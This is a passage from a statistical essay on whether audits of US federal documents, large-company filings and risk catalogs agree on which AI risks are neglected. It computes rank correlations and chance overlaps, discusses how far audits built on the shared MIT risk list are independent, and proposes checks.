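The company limit is low enough to show that hardly any large company discusses gradual disempowerment, unless the passages were filed under a third entry, such as governance failure. All four companies that acknowledge loss of agency are in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing. The federal limit is too high to show whether gradual disempowerment is neglected. If 12% of the documents discussed it, it would be getting nearly as much attention as discrimination.

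### Do federal documents and companies rank the risks alike?

To show whether lawmakers and companies generally neglect the same risks, the table ranks all 24 by each audit. One ranking uses the number of federal documents that mention each risk, and the other uses the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it. Tied risks get the average of the places they occupy. For example, the four risks that none of these companies acknowledge occupy places 21 to 24, so each gets 22.5.

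| Risk | Federal documents | Federal rank | Companies | Company rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 1 | 15% | 10 | 9 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 2 | 7% | 13 | 11 |
| Lack of robustness | 261 | 3 | 18% | 7 | 4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 4 | 0% | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 5 | 26% | 4 | 1 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 6 | 19% | 6 | 0 |
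| Fraud | 160 | 7 | 29% | 3 | 4 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 8 | 12% | 11 | 3 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 9 | 4% | 16 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 10 | 35% | 2 | 8 |
| False information | 91 | 11 | 16% | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12 | 41% | 1 | 11 |
| Unequal performance | 84 | 13 | 4% | 16 | 3 |
| Overreliance | 82 | 14 | 6% | 14 | 0 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 15 | 4% | 16 | 1 |
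| Information-ecosystem pollution | 41 | 16 | 0% | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 18 | 9% | 12 | 6 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 18 | 16% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 18 | 2% | 19 | 1 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 20 | 3% | 18 | 2 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 21 | 0% | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 22 | 25% | 5 | 17 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 23 | 1% | 20 | 3 |
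| AI welfare | 0 | 24 | 0% | 22.5 | 1.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the differences into a single number. Square each difference and add the squares, which gives 1,312.5. Then, with *n* = 24 risks:

1 − (6 × 1,312.5) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 7,875 / 13,800 = 0.43

An exact correction for ties gives the same result to two decimal places. So does switching the counts for fraud and cyberattacks, whose definitions are swapped in the paper by Hung and colleagues.

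A correlation of 0.43 means the two orders are moderately similar. With only 24 risks, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7. Replacing the top-100 figures with estimates for the largest 1,000 companies gives 0.41. Counting only federal documents that treat a risk in detail gives 0.49.

Competitive dynamics and the devaluation of human effort account for 48% of the sum of squares. Without them, the remaining 22 risks have new ranks, the squares add up to 578.5, and the correlation rises to 0.67:

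1 − (6 × 578.5) / (22 × (22² − 1)) = 1 − 3,471 / 10,626 = 0.67

These two were chosen for removal after the data had been seen. They are the two largest disagreements in the table, and removing the largest disagreements will raise almost any correlation. The 0.67 therefore describes only the other 22 risks and is not evidence that the audits agree that well. However, dropping the next two largest disagreements instead, discrimination and governance failure, raises the correlation only to about 0.47. The correlation rises much more when the pair removed is the two categories whose wording seems to capture a related concern.

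The catalogs, company documents and federal documents do not all rank the risks in the same order of attention. The catalogs' ranking correlates at 0.58 with the companies' ranking but only at about 0.2 with the federal one, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Governance failure and competitive dynamics contribute most to that mismatch, since both rank in the federal top four but in the bottom third of the catalogs.

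### The overlap at the bottom

The company and federal rankings can differ in the middle and still have the same few risks near the bottom. The companies' six least acknowledged risks are AI welfare, power centralization, information-ecosystem pollution, competitive dynamics, multi-agent risks and misalignment. The five with the fewest federal mentions are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization, and inequality and worse jobs. Toxic content, environmental harm and misalignment tie for sixth.

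The two groups of six therefore share AI welfare, multi-agent risks and power centralization. If the tie is broken in favor of misalignment, they share that risk too.

Some overlap would occur even if the two rankings were unrelated. Each risk in the companies' lowest six would have a 6-in-24 chance of being in the federal lowest six, so the expected overlap is 6 × 6/24 = 1.5 risks. The probability of sharing at least three risks would be about 0.14 (18,724 of the 134,596 ways to choose six risks from 24), and the probability of sharing at least four would be about 0.02 (2,404 ways).

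So whether the overlap is unremarkable or fairly surprising depends on how one tie is broken. Detailed coverage is a reasonable way to break it. Ten federal documents cover misalignment in detail and 17 cover toxic content in detail, but only two cover environmental harm that way. Environmental harm therefore takes sixth place, and the overlap stays at three.

The overlap also depends on the cutoff. Comparing the lowest five avoids the tie and leaves the same three risks shared. The probability of sharing at least three by chance is about 0.04. With the lowest four, only AI welfare and power centralization are shared, and the probability of sharing at least two by chance is about 0.11. Nobody fixed the cutoff before seeing the results, so quoting only the smallest of these probabilities would be misleading.

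Adding the catalogs strengthens the case for AI welfare and multi-agent risks, which are among the lowest six in all three groups. The catalogs' lowest six include four of the companies' lowest six (AI welfare, multi-agent risks, information-ecosystem pollution and competitive dynamics) but only two of the federal documents'. If the three rankings were unrelated, the chance of at least two risks being in the lowest six of all three would be about 4%.

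These calculations suggest that the overlap is more than coincidence, though the evidence is weak for power centralization, which depends on the federal and company results alone. The calculations can't show what causes the overlap or whether the risks deserve more attention. The chance model assumes that every risk is equally likely to rank at the bottom, but a new or narrowly worded entry is more likely to rank there in every audit that uses the same list.

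## Whether the audits confirm one another independently

Most of the counts that make the same few risks look neglected come from one research group and rely on one list. If something about that list makes a risk look rarer than it is, every study that uses it will probably repeat the mistake. The audits differ from one another, but they have enough in common that five matching results don't amount to five independent confirmations.

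### What the studies share

All five studies in the table use the MIT risk list.

| Study | Material | Who classified or rated it | Authors who also made the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | 74 risk catalogs | One human reviewer per risk | All 10 |
| AGORA map by the MIT AI Risk Initiative | About 1,000 laws and policies | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 13 |
| Hung and colleagues | 684 federal documents from AGORA | Nobody anew: they reused the map's classifications | 3 of 8 |
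| Saeri and colleagues, company audit | 539 documents from 200 companies | GPT-5.2, then a human reviewer | 5 of 8 |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study | The 24 risks themselves | 272 experts | All 5 of the core team |

Slattery, Saeri and Thompson co-wrote all five. The overlap extends to the expert panel. The Delphi study's coauthors, many of whom sat on the panel, include Rokas Gipiškis and Ze Shen Chin, who wrote two of the catalogs, and Daniel Schiff, who helped create AGORA. A few people can't have moved the average of 272 experts much, but the panel and the catalogs come from the same community.

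The studies also share data. The federal counts reuse Claude's readings of passages for the AGORA map, including any errors. Both the federal study and the company audit use expert ratings from the Delphi study.

The studies also differ in important ways. Congress, Apple and the academics who write catalogs produced the documents separately, and the two language models came from different developers.

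### How much five related studies are worth

When several audits have errors that are unrelated, the errors partly cancel out in the average. Related errors cancel less. If *n* audits have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many audits with unrelated errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish. They need it, for instance, when they interview several people in each household, because relatives tend to give similar answers.

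If a single audit's error has variance σ², the average of *n* audits with correlated errors has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and the average of *k* audits with uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/*k*. Setting these equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

Five audits with a correlation of 0.6 would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent audits, because 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5.

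The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *r*. At 0.2 the five audits would be worth 2.8 independent ones, and at 0.9 they would be worth 1.1. The correlation of 0.43 between the federal and company rankings can't substitute for that measurement, because two perfectly accurate audits would also produce similar rankings if lawmakers and companies neglected the same risks.

Whatever the exact correlation, more audits of the same kind would add little. At 0.6, a sixth study using the MIT list would raise the equivalent number of independent audits from 1.47 to 1.50, and adding more such studies could never raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Adding one equally accurate audit with errors unrelated to those of the others would instead raise it to about 2.5.

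The formula also assumes that every pair of studies is equally correlated, which is wrong here. The AGORA map and the federal study share their classifications, so they are practically one audit. The Delphi panel rated risks rather than counting documents. That leaves three separate counts, of catalogs, policy documents and company documents. At a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth about 1.4 independent counts.

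Some errors are specific to one coder and do cancel out. When Saeri and colleagues tested their method for the company audit, pairs of human coders often disagreed about whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk at all. Agreement between coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One coder's mistake on one passage is unlikely to recur in a study of Senate bills, but a flawed definition will recur because every coder works from it.

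### How a list can make a risk look neglected

A broad entry gets more mentions than a narrow one. Suppose a bill orders federal agencies to list their AI systems because Congress has lost track of them. A coder could reasonably count it under governance failure, which covers any oversight that fails to keep pace with AI. The bill could count under AI welfare only if it discussed whether the systems might be sentient. The federal totals for these two risks, 267 and 0, therefore partly reflect how broad each entry is. If the MIT team had split governance failure into outdated laws, understaffed regulators and missing international rules, and the mentions had divided evenly, each entry would have had 89, about as many as discrimination.

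An entry on a narrow subject can still be worded broadly, though. The AI welfare entry covers any ethical consideration about how to treat AI that might be sentient, so one sentence would be enough to count as a hit. The multi-agent entry is broader still and includes conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and a lack of trust between agents. Strict wording can't explain why these two entries get so few hits, but it can explain the low count for information-ecosystem pollution, whose entry covers little besides filter bubbles.

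A risk can also have a low count because it is new. The federal documents go back to January 2020, when hardly anyone used AI agents that could negotiate with one another. Leaving such agents out of a 2021 bill was not neglect, but it still lowers the share of documents that cover multi-agent risks. This is less of a problem for the company audit, since about three-quarters of its documents date from 2025 or 2026. Still, only one of the 100 largest companies acknowledged multi-agent risks.

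Authors often use one name for different risks, or different names for the same risk. Slattery and colleagues call these confusions "jingle-jangle fallacies," a term borrowed from psychology. For example, one author uses "privacy" to mean that a model shouldn't leak its training data, and another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. Auditors undercount a risk when it goes by different names, and they may overcount when one name covers different risks, as they probably did with federal documents about winning the AI "race."

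Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety researchers often treat human-AI interaction as a multi-agent system in which some agents are human. An auditor who searched for "multi-agent" would include those papers even though they aren't about AI systems interacting with each other, while an auditor looking for research on human-AI interaction might miss them.

The audits' coding rules differ on whether material counted under one entry can also count under a neighboring one. Slattery and colleagues counted each risk from a catalog under one entry only. Claude scored every policy document on all 24 risks separately, and GPT-5.2 could give a company passage several labels. In those two audits, a passage goes uncounted under a risk only if the coder thinks it doesn't fit that risk's definition. This is one reason to think *r* is well below 1.

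A risk with no entry in the MIT list can't show up as a gap. Like gradual disempowerment, harm to animals has no entry, though AI could cause it through automated factory farming, for example. Saeri and colleagues concede that their Delphi study probably undercounts risks to animals. Slattery and colleagues also left out catalogs that weren't in English, so if Brazilian trade unions had spent years warning of some danger in Portuguese, all five studies could have missed it.

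This problem may get worse as the list becomes more popular. Slattery and colleagues recommend that companies use its 24 subdomains as a checklist and suggest documenting how they address each relevant one. A company that follows this advice will mention more of the listed risks, and the next audit will record an improvement even if the company manages no risk differently. Both the company and the auditor would still miss unlisted risks. A single dominant list could therefore also cause the "collective blind spots" that Slattery, in the release that FM magazine quoted, feared from incomplete overviews.

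### Reasons to think the neglect is real

A shared list of risks can affect how auditors read a document, but not what its author wrote. Senators want votes and workable laws, company lawyers want to avoid lawsuits over omissions, and academics want to publish a more complete catalog than earlier ones. If writers with such different aims all leave out multi-agent risks, the auditors' shared list is not the obvious explanation.

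Their omissions may still have a common cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that thin coverage of some risks in the archive may come from a general lack of attention to them rather than anything particular to AI governance. A senator and a company lawyer who have never heard of a risk will both leave it out. In that case the neglect is real, but the two omissions don't reflect separate decisions.

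Auditors who didn't use the MIT list found some of the same gaps. Franklin gave the lowest scores to economic and societal risks, and Delaney, Guest and Williams found no company papers on multi-agent safety. Hung and colleagues found that federal documents rarely mention power centralization, inequality or the devaluation of human effort.

The MIT list divides economic risks finely, but that doesn't explain this last gap, the federal documents' sparse coverage of who gains and who loses from AI. Based on the published counts, a single entry for the three risks would have between 36 mentions (if the same documents mention all three) and 73 (if no document mentions more than one). Even with 73, it would rank only eighth from the bottom of the 22 remaining entries.

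The same check works for companies. None of the largest 100 acknowledged power centralization, and 3% acknowledged inequality and unemployment. If the two risks were merged into one entry, exactly 3% of companies would acknowledge it, the sixth lowest share among 23 entries, whereas at least 44% of the catalogs would cover it.

The neglect also has a plausible cause, which Hung and colleagues proposed for the federal gaps: the harm is often diffuse or gradual, and nobody is clearly responsible for it. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink," in which many actors share responsibility and none ends up holding it. They add that a developer who slows down for safety bears the whole burden while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

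This explanation fits some risks better than others. Disinformation also does diffuse harm, yet 19% of federal documents mention it. The experts held the companies that deploy AI responsible for multi-agent risks. They held the same companies least responsible for power centralization, yet companies were almost equally silent about both risks. The lack of a responsible party therefore can't fully explain the silence about multi-agent risks. Deployers may not know that experts hold them responsible, or may disagree.

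### Where each explanation runs into trouble

The list alone doesn't explain the gaps, because some risks rank differently in audits that use the same list. Competitive dynamics and the devaluation of human effort each rank high in either the federal or the company audit and low in the other. Both audits word these entries identically, so much of the difference must come from the documents they examined.

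Although a shared list makes agreement between audits less convincing, it has the advantage of making disagreement more informative, since the list can't easily be the reason for it.

Disagreement between audits can also show that an entry's definition works. Failing to find a risk in one set of documents means little if coders using the same definition never find it anywhere. Coders found power centralization in many catalogs, but almost never in federal and company documents, using the same definition. The definition is evidently good enough to recognize the risk when an author discusses it.

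There is no such positive result for AI welfare or multi-agent risks, since no audit using the MIT list has found either in more than 7% of its documents. Nobody has shown that coders reliably recognize these risks, although their definitions look easy to satisfy. The test is also incomplete for power centralization, because humans coded the catalogs while language models did most of the coding for the other documents. It shows that the definition works, but not that Claude or GPT-5.2 applies it well.

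The other lists aren't fully separate from the MIT one, which is a problem for the opposing view. Franklin says the 11 risks with almost no coverage "appear regularly in technical safety research and strategic assessments," so that list draws on some of the same literature as the catalogs. Delaney and colleagues took their research approaches from the published agendas of AI safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh developed their own detailed categories but adapted the broader ones from earlier work, apparently including the 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. The MIT list started from the 2022 successor to that taxonomy.

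So the outside audits should count for more than another study with the MIT list would, but for less than the full extra audit in the calculation above. They also confirm less than they seem to, because a low average for economic risks in Franklin's audit could reflect good coverage of concentrated power and none of lost jobs.

### Judging each risk separately

The lack of attention to AI welfare in the audited documents is almost certainly real. Most causes of a false gap don't apply, since the entry is easy to satisfy, there is no similar entry it could be confused with, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its model tends to overcount. The model found no federal documents that mention AI welfare, and only a consistent failure to recognize the topic could have hidden many. If it randomly missed half of such documents, it would miss all of a group of five only about 3% of the time.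 Hagendorff's 2020 review of ethics guidelines, which predates the MIT list, found a similar gap.

The gap in multi-agent risks is probably also real, and it has the best support from outside the MIT list. But newness explains more of this gap than of the one in AI welfare, because people have speculated about conscious machines for generations, while companies have only recently begun to deploy agents that deal with other companies' agents. If newness is the main cause, the share for multi-agent risks should rise quickly in documents from 2026 and 2027 without anyone campaigning for it. The gap would be better described as neglect if the share stays near 1% while such agents become common.

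The gap in coverage of power centralization is hard to attribute to how the risk is defined, though antitrust law may fill part of it. No outside audit has published a separate score for the risk, so the only evidence of its low coverage in law and business is two counts by overlapping teams. The finding for multi-agent risks has more support, even though power centralization has the better-tested definition.

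The evidence is weakest for information-ecosystem pollution, because three audits used the same definitions and so separated it from disinformation in the same way. A high *r* is most plausible here. The audits can't show whether authors ignore the loss of a shared reality or discuss it as disinformation.

The audits don't agree on competitive dynamics. The federal figure probably includes much talk of winning the AI race, so it doesn't prove attention to the risk. Nor is the company figure enough to establish general neglect.

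No auditor has looked for gradual disempowerment, and the Delphi study shows how an audit can miss a risk this way. Saeri and colleagues use an argument very close to that of Kulveit and colleagues to explain why some risks persist despite mitigations. But their survey had no entry for gradual disempowerment, so the panel never rated it as a risk of its own. They also note that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top of the severity scale than a gradual social change, so the panel might have rated gradual disempowerment too low even if it had its own entry.

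### Checks that would tell the explanations apart

The easiest check would be to write or collect 30 documents that discuss AI welfare, concentrated power or colluding agents in varied language, mix them into the archive and run the same classification again. If the model found 28 of them, the low counts would be hard to dispute. If it found ten, the counts would need correcting, and the missed documents would show which wordings the model overlooks.

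Another check is to code the same documents with two unrelated lists. CSET notes that AGORA already has its own classification of risk factors, harms and governance strategies, which the MIT categories were meant to complement. Researchers could take the documents that AGORA's own labels connect with, say, market power and count how many the MIT map records as not covering power centralization. A large number would suggest that the apparent neglect comes from the MIT list or the model, while a small number would support the finding that the neglect is real.

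Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did something similar with 3,555 research papers. One of them labeled each paper twice, once using only the categories of the paper's own field and once using those of both AI ethics and AI safety. The combined list revealed shared topics that a single field's list would hide, such as ethics papers on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). To keep habit from influencing the labels, they shuffled the papers and the order of the categories.

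Their study also illustrates why the two codings should be done by people who can't see each other's answers. In a separate step, they and a language model each scored how papers engage with the other field. Agreement was modest at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of those changes were surely improvements, but the higher kappas no longer measure agreement between two independent readings.

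Merging and splitting entries would test how much a ranking depends on how the list divides its subject matter. The published totals give only a range for a merged entry, as with the 36 to 73 documents above, but anyone with the document-level data could calculate the exact number. A good test would try hundreds of reasonable divisions. A risk that stays near the bottom in nearly all of them is thinly covered. If its rank varies widely, as it probably would for information-ecosystem pollution, its low rank reflects the list's divisions more than the amount of coverage.

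None of these checks can reveal a risk that every list lacks. To find one, someone would have to build a list from sources outside the field, such as union grievances, insurance claims, competition cases, complaints to consumer agencies and interviews with people who have never read an AI risk catalog, without consulting the MIT list until the new one was finished. If power centralization and the devaluation of human effort still appeared, in different words, that would be much better confirmation than another audit with the same 24 entries. Anything new on the list might be a risk that all the present audits miss.

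Comparing budgets would depend less on anyone's choice of words. A competition authority that assigns 20 lawyers to AI companies is working on concentrated power even if no AI law mentions it, and a stock exchange that pays for controls on interacting trading programs is working on a multi-agent risk. If institutions turned out to spend substantial amounts on risks that the documents don't mention, the audits would have found a gap in documentation rather than effort. Someone would still have to decide which spending belongs to which risk, so this count would also need at least two lists.
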